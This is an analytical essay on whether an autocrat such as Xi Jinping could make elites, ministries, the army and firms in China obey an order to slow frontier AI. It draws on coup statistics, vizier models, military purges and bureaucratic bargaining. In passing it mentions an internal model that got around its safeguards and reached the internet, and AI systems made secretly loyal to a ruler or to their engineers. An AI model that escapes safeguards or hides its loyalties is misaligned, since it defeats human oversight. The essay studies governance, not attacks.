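# Internal rivalry among firms, agencies and factions inside autocratic states, and whether an order to slow AI would be obeyed

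## What would it mean for a ruler to be unchallenged at home?

An autocrat is a ruler whom no free election can remove and no independent court can bind. Xi Jinping is one today, and Joseph Stalin was one in the Soviet Union. In AI governance, the field concerned with how states and companies should steer artificial intelligence, one argument is that such a ruler could develop AI more cautiously than competing companies would. The reasoning is that he has no rivals at home to push him to move faster, and he can order everyone to slow down if the technology starts to look dangerous.

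Whether a ruler could slow AI at home depends on the people around and below him. Autocracies contain elite factions (groups of senior figures who gain and lose office together), ministries, armed forces, provinces and companies, and any of these may gain by racing ahead or by hiding their progress. China is the main case because its companies are closer than any other autocracy's to building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and Russia offer comparisons.

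### The single-ruler argument

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI developers hurry because rivals would overtake them if they didn't.
2. A sole ruler has no rival at home.
3. He bears much of the loss if AI goes wrong, so he prefers caution.
4. The people below him carry out his orders.

Therefore he can slow AI down.

The claim about hurry has good support, some of it from the companies themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the American AI company Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute. By 30 November Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. OpenAI, a leading competitor, had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Both companies acknowledge that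 slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delays could be read as evidence against the claim, since two companies with fierce rivals slowed down anyway, but they look modest. The speed limit Anthropic is trying out is a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on later models.

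The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in its guide *Extreme power concentration* that a sole AI developer, having no competition, "wouldn't have competitive pressures to skimp on safety". That developer has no competitor anywhere, whereas the ruler in the single-ruler argument is unchallenged only in his own country. He also trains no models himself and has to get other people to train them slowly, which is why the argument needs a premise about orders. 80,000 Hours also worries that, on the way to such a position, the stakes of competition might rise so far that powerful people take risky bets to avoid losing out. A ruler who still has to fend off challengers would be part of that competition.

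An autocrat with perfect command at home might still race because he fears the United States, and Beijing has some grounds for that fear. Amodei wants to keep the AI lead of democracies over autocracies as large as possible and supports export controls on advanced chips (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research group Omdia, told reporters that AI is a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing has no interest in putting at risk. If China keeps racing, that alone doesn't refute the single-ruler argument, which concerns only pressure from inside the state.

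The ruler would probably bear a good part of the loss. A state that lost control of a very powerful AI system would be among the first victims, and few people in it have more to lose than the ruler. Chinese leaders talk as if they see this. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Premier Li Qiang has warned that the world risks "losing control" of the technology if governments regulate it too slowly (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*). Xi himself, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine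 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. MIRI chose its quotations to show that China wants to cooperate, so they are not a representative sample of what Chinese leaders say about AI. Leaders also give up far less by issuing a warning than by slowing development.

The bigger problem with this premise is that the ruler also collects the gains. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how military and government leaders could replace their human staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. The paper is about seizing power, but a ruler already in power would find such systems at least as attractive. The soldiers and officials he depends on may ignore him or turn on him, and loyal AI systems would relieve him of both fears. Since he could lose everything in an accident but gain lifelong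 safety from success, his exposure to the loss doesn't determine whether he would go slowly or gamble.

### Three senses of "unchallenged"

"Unchallenged" can mean different things, and a ruler who is unchallenged in one sense may be badly challenged in another.

A ruler is secure in office when nobody at home can remove him, but he may still not get the decisions he wants. The Wanli Emperor of Ming China was never in danger of losing his throne. From the 1580s he wanted his third son to succeed him, but his officials insisted on the eldest. After some fifteen years of petitions and obstruction, he gave in and named the eldest as heir in 1601.

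Control of decisions means that nobody at home can block or dilute what the ruler decides. Nikita Khrushchev had much of this control in November 1962, when he split the regional organisations of the Soviet Communist Party into industrial and agricultural branches. The Central Committee approved the change even though many regional bosses hated it. But Khrushchev did not have security. His colleagues removed him in October 1964 and undid the split a month later. He also could not count on the people below him. In 1959 the Party chief of Ryazan region promised to triple meat deliveries, then slaughtered so many animals to meet that target that he crippled production for years.

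Obedience means that subordinates carry out the ruler's decisions. General Leopoldo Galtieri, president of Argentina in 1982, had obedient forces, which landed on the Falkland Islands that April when the ruling junta ordered them to. But he had to agree on the invasion with the heads of the navy and the air force, who sat in the junta with him, and his fellow generals removed him within days of the Argentine surrender in June.

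The premise that a sole ruler has no rival at home assumes both that his position is secure and that he controls policy. If he could be ousted, as autocrats sometimes are by their own inner circle, he may speed up AI to please someone whose support he needs. If he lacks control, colleagues can weaken his order to slow AI before it leaves the capital. The separate premise that his orders are carried out depends on obedience, which a ruler can lack even when he has both security and control.

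Economists describe that last problem in terms of principals and agents. A principal gives a task, and an agent carries it out, with interests of his own and information that the principal lacks. A homeowner who hires a builder, for example, can't see the wiring behind the plaster, and the builder would rather use cheaper cable. In an autocracy the chain is much longer, and an order can weaken at each link. The top leadership gives a task to a ministry, the ministry hands it to a provincial office, the office presses a company, and the company's managers instruct their researchers. Almost everyone in the middle is both an agent and a principal.

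The gap in information is especially wide with AI, because the people who train a model know far more about it than any official does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay explaining Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) argued that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. A ruler can require developers to hold a model back, but he relies on them to train it carefully and to do most of the inspection. Whether they comply depends partly on what he can see and punish.

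### Who answers to whom in China

In China, the centre is the Communist Party leadership and the central government in Beijing. The bodies around and below it would have to pass on or obey an order to slow AI.

| Part of the system | What it is | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | The Politburo and its small Standing Committee, with Xi Jinping as general secretary | On paper, the Party's Central Committee |
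| State Council | The cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, with ministries for industry, science, state security and so on | The Party leadership |
| Provinces | 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland, each with a Party secretary who outranks the governor | The Party leadership, which chooses their top officials |
| People's Liberation Army | The armed forces, with research programmes of their own | The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs; the ministries have no command over it |
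| Private AI companies | The firms that train most of the leading models | Their owners, and any regulator or local government with a hold on them |

The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* lists the major players as the internet groups Tencent and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and the younger firms Zhipu AI and Kimi. None of them is a government department, so an order from Xi to slow down would have to pass through officials to private managers, who have investors and competitors to think about.

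Most local offices in China answer to two superiors, an arrangement called *tiao-kuai*, roughly "branches and lumps". A branch (*tiao*) is a vertical line that runs from a ministry in Beijing down through its provincial and city offices. A lump (*kuai*) is a territory with its own government. A city's industry bureau belongs to both, so it reports up the branch towards the industry ministry and also to the mayor. When the ministry and the mayor want different things, the bureau can't satisfy both, and it is more likely to side with the mayor, who is closer.

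Rank also limits the ministries' power. A ministry has the same rank as a province, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders, so a province can contest or ignore what a ministry decides. Only someone who outranks both can settle the matter, which in practice means the State Council or the Party leadership. An order to slow AI would therefore carry more weight if it came from that level. If it came from a single ministry, the provinces would receive it as something closer to a request. The ministries also don't all want the same thing from AI.

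The central government has worked on this weakness for decades. After Mao's death it gave provinces wide powers to approve investment and raise taxes, but found this left it with no independent means of enforcing standards. In the 1990s it began to build its own agencies alongside the provincial ones, mostly for economic regulation. Provinces still resisted occasionally. In 1993, for example, Zhejiang's legislature declined to re-elect the governor Beijing had chosen. The army is the major exception, because the Central Military Commission commands it directly and no province can use it against Beijing.

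The News International notes that many local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent to move in. Under the double line, the same governments would have to help enforce a slowdown against those companies. Su, the Omdia analyst, thinks China's centralised authority over infrastructure and business may leave it better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that either government is ready for one. Su could well be right about disasters, which are visible and frighten everybody at once. But a precautionary slowdown would come before anything had gone badly wrong, so local officials would have to give up measurable investment to guard against a danger they couldn't yet see.

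### Where Beijing stands in December 2026

Beijing has given no order to slow frontier AI. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

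A day later Guo sounded milder. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he gave development and security equal weight and wanted countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He also pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released on 14 September. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks with frontier models and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Amodei has largely the same worries, so Beijing seems to agree with much of his view of the risks but to reject the solution, at least when Americans propose it.

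On 2 December, senior advisers again rejected US calls to slow frontier AI research, at a forum in Hong Kong that produced no new rule (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals (Kanchwala 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. That is a striking position for a senior figure in an autocracy, because the single-ruler argument expects an autocrat to override market forces.

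Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, was more cautious. He said companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. This is a problem for Gao's narrower restriction, because officials who want to stop a system before it exceeds its design need someone to warn them in time, and by Xue's account even the companies may not be able to.

Gao, Gong and Xue only advise, and Beijing could still change course. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. An order to slow frontier AI is still hypothetical, so the evidence on how it would fare has to come from theory, what happened when Beijing told other industries to stop, and the narrower orders that AI companies have already received.

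## How safe are autocrats from their own inner circle?

Most autocrats who lose power against their will lose it to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. This category includes every exit except a natural death or a prescribed procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Svolik could establish how the ruler fell in 303 of these cases.

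| How the ruler fell | Number | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising drove him out | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal of a ruler by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Insiders are members of the ruler's inner circle, government or security forces. Coups are still by far the most common form of removal when rulers who lasted less than a year are excluded.

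The 68% is a share of 316 rulers, a group that excludes those who died of natural causes or retired on schedule, so it doesn't mean that insiders bring down two-thirds of all autocrats. It indicates where a threat to Xi would probably come from, but not how likely he is to fall in a given year. Classifying some of the cases also takes judgement. Svolik counts Khrushchev's fall in 1964 as a coup, though the Central Committee approved it at a formal meeting and Svolik treats a vote by a ruling body as constitutional in other cases.

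Still, reclassifying a few borderline cases would not close the gap between 205 and 32. An autocrat who wants to keep his job has to worry most about a small number of senior people.

### Small grabs and the threat of a coup

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) offers a model of why some rulers live with this danger for decades while others escape it. In the model, a ruler can't govern alone. He depends on a ruling coalition, the people whose joint support is enough to keep the regime in power, and he shares offices and money with them. No court can enforce that bargain, so the ruler is always tempted to take a little more than his share, and his allies can respond only by threatening to overthrow him.

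A hypothetical example shows why the threat often fails. Suppose a minister's position is worth 100 to him, and the ruler takes a tenth of it. The minister can accept the remaining 90 or join a plot. If the plot has an 80% chance of success, and failure means prison or death, which we value at zero, then joining is worth 80 on average, so he accepts the loss. If the ruler had tried to take half, leaving him 50, he would have joined.

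Now the ruler is a little stronger, and the next plot has a 70% chance of success. The minister's position is worth 90, so a plot is worth 63 to him. Accepting another 10% cut leaves him with 81, so he gives way again. After enough rounds, no plot has a realistic chance.

Even a far-sighted minister would find it hard to rebel early, because the ruler makes most of his power grabs in secret or in a form that has an innocent explanation. A new commander for the palace guard, for example, might be a routine appointment. The minister also can't act alone, and any colleague he approaches might report him.

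Svolik derives two kinds of regime from this. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still credibly threaten a rebellion, which restrains the ruler imperfectly. In an established autocracy, the ruler has gathered so much power that they no longer can. Svolik expects few rulers to get that far, because each attempt to take more power could set off a rebellion. Those who do tend to leave office for reasons unrelated to their allies. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign army toppled Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi.

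Formal bodies such as a politburo can make a contested autocracy more stable. When leaders meet regularly under known rules, the ruler's allies notice sooner if he tries to take more power, and they are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. These rules bind a ruler only if his allies could remove him. Collective leadership worked in China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were first among equals, but it had not restrained Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping.

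Svolik published the book in 2012, just as Xi was taking over. Xi has since openly done what the rules were meant to prevent. In 2018 he had the two-term limit on the presidency abolished, and analysts widely expect him to secure a fourth five-year term as Party leader in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). By Svolik's logic, if a ruler openly grabs power and nobody punishes him, his allies probably can't punish him. Xi therefore looks like an established autocrat, the only kind who fits the premise that a sole ruler has no rival at home.

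### Why a frightened ruler picks weak deputies

Whom a ruler appoints also depends on how safe he feels. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, modelled a dictator choosing a vizier, or chief minister, whom plotters may approach for help. A competent vizier is good at telling a serious plot from a hopeless one, so he knows when he would gain from treason. A mediocre one can't tell, so he is safer staying loyal. Competence therefore makes a vizier more dangerous as well as more useful, and a weak ruler does better with a mediocre one.

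A ruler can threaten a terrible punishment for treason, but Egorov and Sonin point out that he can only carry it out if he survives. A vizier who has backed the winning side has nothing to fear from a dead ruler, so the threat is weakest in the cases where the ruler needs it.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reached a similar conclusion by considering subordinates' prospects under another ruler. A mediocre minister will work harder to keep the present ruler in power because he depends entirely on him, whereas a talented one can hope that the next ruler will want him too. This should apply especially to AI researchers, whose skills are valuable to almost anyone.

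In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the vizier model's two creators later called it a "toy model" that shows roughly how things work but is poor for precise forecasts. That seems right, since plenty of secure rulers have appointed fools and a few insecure ones have had brilliant ministers. But the mechanism matters for AI because someone has to understand an AI model well enough to see that it is becoming dangerous, and then tell the ruler. If the ruler picks his AI chief for loyalty, the work may well go more slowly, but he is also less likely to hear about a problem in time.

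### Dividing the men with guns

Rulers have to arm somebody, both against foreign enemies and against their own people, and Svolik notes that soldiers can use the same means against the regime that they use to crush the opposition. Arming an ally also has an advantage, although the same weapons would let him take over. Meng, Paine and Powell (2022), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that where institutions are weak, an ally has good reason to believe a ruler's promises only if he could hurt the ruler for breaking them.

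Autocrats commonly protect themselves by dividing their armed forces. Saddam Hussein kept a Republican Guard apart from the regular army, and then a Special Republican Guard to watch Baghdad. Saudi Arabia has a National Guard outside the defence ministry, and Iran has its Revolutionary Guards. A general who wants to seize the capital must then either recruit officers from a rival force, any of whom might expose him, or be ready to fight that force.

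Keeping several separate armed forces makes coups harder to carry out, but it deliberately makes those forces rivals. They compete for money, weapons and the ruler's favour, and have reason to keep information from each other. If the ruler later wants to merge them, one of them stands to lose everything.

That is roughly what happened in Russia in June 2023. The Wagner Group, a largely state-funded private army run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had been fighting in Ukraine alongside the regular army. Prigozhin spent months publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, of starving his men of ammunition. Wagner began as a force whose actions Moscow could deny, and Vladimir Putin may never have meant it as a counterweight to the army, but he let it grow into one. Then the defence ministry ordered all such units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's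 independence, and Putin backed the order.

Prigozhin refused, and on 24 June his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. The column got within about 200 kilometres of the capital before he called it off under a deal that the Belarusian leader Alexander Lukashenko had brokered. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

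Prigozhin insisted that he was after the army's leaders, not Putin. Putin stayed in office, but obedience broke down badly for a day. Few regular units joined Prigozhin, but few tried to stop him either. Wagner had followed orders for years while they brought it money, weapons and fame, and it mutinied over an order that would have dissolved it. Although an AI company has no tanks, its managers might also fight hardest against an order that threatened the company's existence. The ruler may not learn much about their obedience from the years when he was paying them to grow.

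### Xi and his generals

The present Central Military Commission had seven members when Xi formed it in October 2022, and five have since fallen from power. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his post in 2023. The Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, and Miao Hua, who ran political work in the army, in October 2025.

In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang's fall was the biggest surprise, because his father had been a close friend of Xi's father and he was the most senior officer with combat experience, from the 1979 war with Vietnam.

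The formal steps took most of the year. The two men lost their seats on the state's version of the commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the Party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that investigators found they had taken huge bribes, formed "self-serving cliques" and been disloyal to the Party, and that their cases would go to military prosecutors.

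The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in late October, along with 31 others. The list included Ma Xingrui, a civilian and former Politburo member, as Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026) shows. The commission now consists of Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in the army's political and discipline apparatus. He joined the Politburo at the same meeting, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

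The purge below the commission goes deeper than the official announcements suggest. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, built a database of generals and lieutenant generals for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. By February 2026 it listed 36 officers confirmed purged since 2022 and another 65 who had missed events they should have attended. Of the 47 officers who held the top rank of general in 2022 or reached it later, 41 were in one of these two groups. An absence isn't proof of a purge, and some of the missing may come back, as one former theatre commander did for a while.

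Many analysts see Xi's purges as a sign of his strength. In *Xi is purging. Is this Stalinism?*, Browne (2026) reports that Christopher Johnson, a former CIA analyst, thinks Xi is in firm control of himself and the military. Browne adds that the generals did not resist and that there were no signs of rebellion in the ranks. Before January, some observers thought Zhang Youxia could hold Xi in check, but Journal of Democracy treats this theory as wishful thinking, since Xi then removed him.

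Others think Xi acted out of distrust. Konstantin Sonin, who helped develop the vizier model and is an expert on Stalin's purges, told Browne that Xi's moves look like "reactions to an acute threat". The official charges of clique-building support this view, though the Party could have invented them to justify removing men for other reasons. ISDP's *Command without Trust* notes that Zhang never openly contradicted Xi in his official speeches. Xi had also promoted most of these men himself. Lin and colleagues count 35 officers he made general from 2020 onwards, 32 of whom appear to have come under investigation.

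Mastery and distrust don't exclude each other. One concerns what Xi is able to do and the other concerns why he does it. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, cite earlier research which found that dictators tend to purge military elites when the risk of retaliation is temporarily low. If that holds for China, a purge on this scale is good evidence that Xi thought he could get away with it. It says much less about whether he was afraid. (That research leaned heavily on rulers who had taken power in coups, which Xi did not.)

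In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026) examined the careers of 43 officers purged between 2023 and the end of 2025 for evidence of Xi's motive. If Xi had been targeting a faction, most of them should have had ties to each other. Eighteen had served with or near He Weidong and ten with Miao Hua, but only four came from the army unit where the two men had supposedly built their clique, and most had no career link to either.

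The order of events also fits a corruption investigation that kept uncovering more cases. Up to June 2024, nearly all those purged came from the missile force or weapons procurement, and afterwards most came from elsewhere. Wuthnow concludes that Xi mainly wanted an army fit to fight. However, career records don't show private friendships, and Wuthnow's list ends before the fall of Zhang Youxia, which he thinks best fits the explanation that Xi acted out of fear.

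Xi's choice of replacements will provide more evidence on whether he acted out of distrust. By Egorov and Sonin's logic, a frightened ruler would choose loyal officers with little talent and no following, or leave posts empty. By Lin and colleagues' count, only 11 of 52 key posts had a regular holder in February, and acting officers filled another 23. By August many senior posts still had acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). James Char, a Singapore-based scholar of the Chinese military, told The Straits Times that he doesn't expect the commission to be full again before the Party congress in late 2027. The distrust explanation will look weak if Xi then appoints experienced commanders with networks of their own, and much stronger if he appoints outsiders who owe him everything or leaves the seats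 empty again. Signs of precaution, such as a sudden reshuffle of the troops around Beijing, would also support it.

On present evidence Xi is secure in office and doesn't trust many of the people under him. His security doesn't guarantee that they obey him, and Wuthnow's finding weakens the single-ruler argument. In 2014 Xi gathered his senior officers at Gutian and told them to clean up corruption. He brought down two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission as a warning, and rebuilt the system of supervision so that several separate bodies would report to him on the army. Corruption spread anyway, often among men he had picked, and some of the supervisors were later brought down too.

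That happened in the part of the state that Xi commands most directly. He could punish almost anyone he caught, but for about a decade he couldn't get enough people to stop.

### Does fear at home speed AI up or slow it down?

An insecure ruler has an obvious reason to hurry with AI, because it can read officers' messages and track who meets whom on a scale that human informers can't match. In Svolik's model, this makes plots less likely to succeed. If surveillance cuts a plot's chances from 80% to 40%, the ruler can take more than half of the minister's 100 in one go, and the minister will still do better by accepting the loss than by plotting. A ruler who expects to lose power next year, and perhaps his life, also has little reason to turn down a gamble that might save him just because it could end badly in ten years.

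Most of the surveillance doesn't need a frontier model, though. Existing systems can search messages and recognise faces, so a ruler who mainly wants to watch his generals could do much of that while holding back the most dangerous research. But replacing soldiers and officials with AI would take systems that are both very capable and dependably loyal. Fear would therefore give a ruler the strongest motive to pursue frontier AI if he had given up on trusting people altogether.

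The ruler's allies would have the opposite interest. In a contested autocracy, they should treat a mass-surveillance AI system under his control as a power grab, perhaps the last one they could resist, and try to block it. But they might not notice in time, because the system could arrive in pieces, each presented as a modernisation of the police or the army. Svolik expects allies to let small steps like these pass.

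The ruler has a reason for restraint, because whoever runs the AI project becomes a potential rival. The project's head would control something the ruler needs and doesn't understand, and the project's engineers might make the AI loyal to themselves without any outsider being able to detect it. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two co-authors are extending the vizier model to include a deputy who can try to take the ruler's place, and the head of a national AI project would fit that role well.

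A ruler who feared such a person could keep the project small, which would slow it down, or put someone loyal but mediocre in charge, with the drawbacks already described. He could also set up two or three rival projects to watch each other, as rulers do with armies. This would protect him from any one of them, but each project's leaders would want to impress him by getting ahead, which would recreate at home the race that a sole ruler was supposed to avoid.

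A ruler who holds AI back because he fears its managers might let the work speed up as soon as he found managers he trusted, however dangerous the technology had become. For that reason, I expect most insecure autocrats to choose speed over restraint. But I am inferring this from models of coups, and no autocrat has yet faced this choice with AI powerful enough to decide the outcome.

Xi seems secure enough that neither fear has to dominate his AI policy today. That could change as he ages. He is 73 and has no succession plan, and once he names an heir, that person will have a claim to his job and a reason to take it early. Xi has also made it more dangerous to deliver bad news. After Zhang's fall, the Lowy Institute's *Purging the generals confirms Xi's absolute power* asked whether officers would still be willing to give Xi frank advice. A general who had to report that the army's AI programme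 was going too fast or had been hiding its progress would have the same reason to keep quiet.

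## Do ministries and the armed forces want the same thing from AI?

Even a ruler whom nobody can remove needs officials to turn his wishes into rules. If Xi decided to slow frontier AI, they would have to specify which models the order covered, who would test them and who was exempt. Several ministries would want to write the order, and their versions would differ.

### How Beijing's ministries bargain

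*Policy Making in China* (1988), by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, is the classic account of such disputes. It covers large energy projects, including the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze, which Mao had favoured in the 1950s. In 1984 the State Council approved a version of the dam in principle. Chongqing, a river port upstream, then pushed for a higher water level so that large ships could reach its docks, even though a bigger reservoir would force more people to move. The leadership ordered new studies in 1986, and the legislature did not approve the dam until 1992.

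This delay happened without anyone defying an order. The rule of rank that lets a province ignore a ministry also applies between ministries. A ministry that needs another's money, permits or data can't demand them, so it has to offer something in return. If the two can't agree, they can appeal to the top leaders, who have time for only a few such quarrels, or settle on wording vague enough for both to sign. Under this system, which scholars call fragmented authoritarianism, ministries and localities bargain over policy and keep changing it as they carry it out.

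Lieberthal warned in 1992 that the theory was based on economic decisions and might fit other fields less well. AI is hard to classify because Beijing treats it both as an industry and as a matter of national security.

Andrew Mertha revised the theory in a 2009 article, *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, after studying fights over dams in south-west China. He found that journalists, activists and officials from minor agencies could sometimes force their way into the bargaining. At Dujiangyan in Sichuan, heritage officials and journalists presented a planned dam as a threat to an ancient irrigation system, and the province dropped it in 2003. Tens of thousands of villagers protested against another Sichuan dam, at Pubugou, in 2004, but they had no comparable allies inside the government, and the dam went ahead.

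AI companies and scholars joined the bargaining in 2023, as Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan describe in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. That April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required developers to guarantee that all their training data and all their models' output were true and accurate, which is effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes. The search company Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules, published in July, included many of the scholars' suggestions.

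Seven bodies signed those rules, with the CAC first and the planning commission second. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a sign of rank, which affects budgets and careers. Officials may therefore fight over a rule for reasons that have little to do with AI.

It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved. By 2023 the leadership badly wanted growth and might have softened the draft without any lobbying from Baidu. But even though the CAC is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, its strict draft lasted only three months.

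### Five bodies with a stake in AI

| Body | What it mainly wants from AI | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Content that stays within the Party's limits | Register and audit public AI services, and keep them off the market |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | A strong AI industry, and factories that use its products | Write industrial standards, steer support to companies, and oversee the agency that manages the defence industry |
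| Planning commission (NDRC) | Growth that fits the national plan | Influence large investments, oversee data centres and data policy, and help to screen foreign takeovers |
| Science ministry (MOST) | Research breakthroughs | Run national research programmes and set rules for ethics reviews |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Protection against spies, subversion and leaks | Investigate and detain people, and stop them from leaving the country |

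The CAC already decides which chatbots the public can use, and in 2025 it told large companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips, so it looks like the natural body to enforce a slowdown. But its main AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. The 2023 rules don't cover a company that trains a model and uses it only in its own laboratory, where a model that speeds up AI research would do much of its work.

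The NDRC has a better means of controlling AI development. It oversees compute infrastructure, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Officials can count data centres more easily than they can judge what a model might do. But the NDRC's main task is to keep the economy growing, and a slowdown would require it to hold back one of the few industries with strong momentum.

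The science ministry led AI policy after the national AI plan of 2017, but has since lost influence. A reorganisation in 2023 placed it under a new Party commission and moved some of its work elsewhere. Its lead on ethics reviews is no longer secure either. It led the drafting of national rules on them in 2023, but in August 2026 a vice-minister at MIIT announced that several cities were trying out ethics reviews for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

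Which agency leads on AI has tended to depend on how confident China's leaders feel. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The CAC became dominant between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy was growing fast enough (8.4% in 2021) for leaders to risk a crackdown on technology firms. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and growth for the year fell to 3.1%, the NDRC rose to challenge the CAC, and Beijing postponed its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

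Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could compete with the best American ones, but China's economy stayed weak. For the first time since 2017, Beijing's two usual signals conflicted, with technical progress favouring control and the weak economy favouring growth. Singer and Sheehan did not name a leading agency for this period.

Four periods in eight years are weak evidence for a general pattern, especially since the explanation came after most of the events. If the pattern holds, Beijing is most likely to restrain AI when it thinks China has caught up, and least likely when it thinks the United States is extending its lead. The controls of 2020–22 covered what algorithms and deepfakes showed the public and did not limit how capable a model could become, so even a return to control might not restrict frontier research.

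### What the security minister is afraid of

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, might seem a likely ally for anyone in Beijing who wanted to slow AI. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slower pace, he published the essay that listed six risks from the technology. It appeared in the CAC's magazine, so the CAC is evidently willing to publish the ministry's views on this subject.

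Most of the dangers Chen described come from people, many of them foreign. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he put "hostile forces" near the top because they could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn citizens against each other. He also worried about foreign intelligence agencies that mine Chinese data, and about AI that finds flaws in software and writes programs to exploit them. He added that countries leading in AI might monopolise technical standards and keep their best systems closed. He didn't mention the American calls to slow down.

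Someone with these fears has a reason to speed up, since strong AI of its own would help China defend itself against foreign AI. Chen seems to think so. In the translation of his essay in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and treats innovation as the driving force and security as a minimum requirement. In April he had written in the Party's leading theory journal that military AI was becoming a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

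Ministers who write in official magazines keep close to the leader's line, and Chen cites Xi's instructions in his opening paragraph, so his essay reveals little about what his ministry argues in private. But Chen did call for quickly setting up a system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported, and other bodies had already begun to compete over the rules for such a system.

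### Many rule-writers, no independent tester

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, repeated Beijing's promise to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin reported that officials also planned separate laws on data, compute and algorithms, along with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

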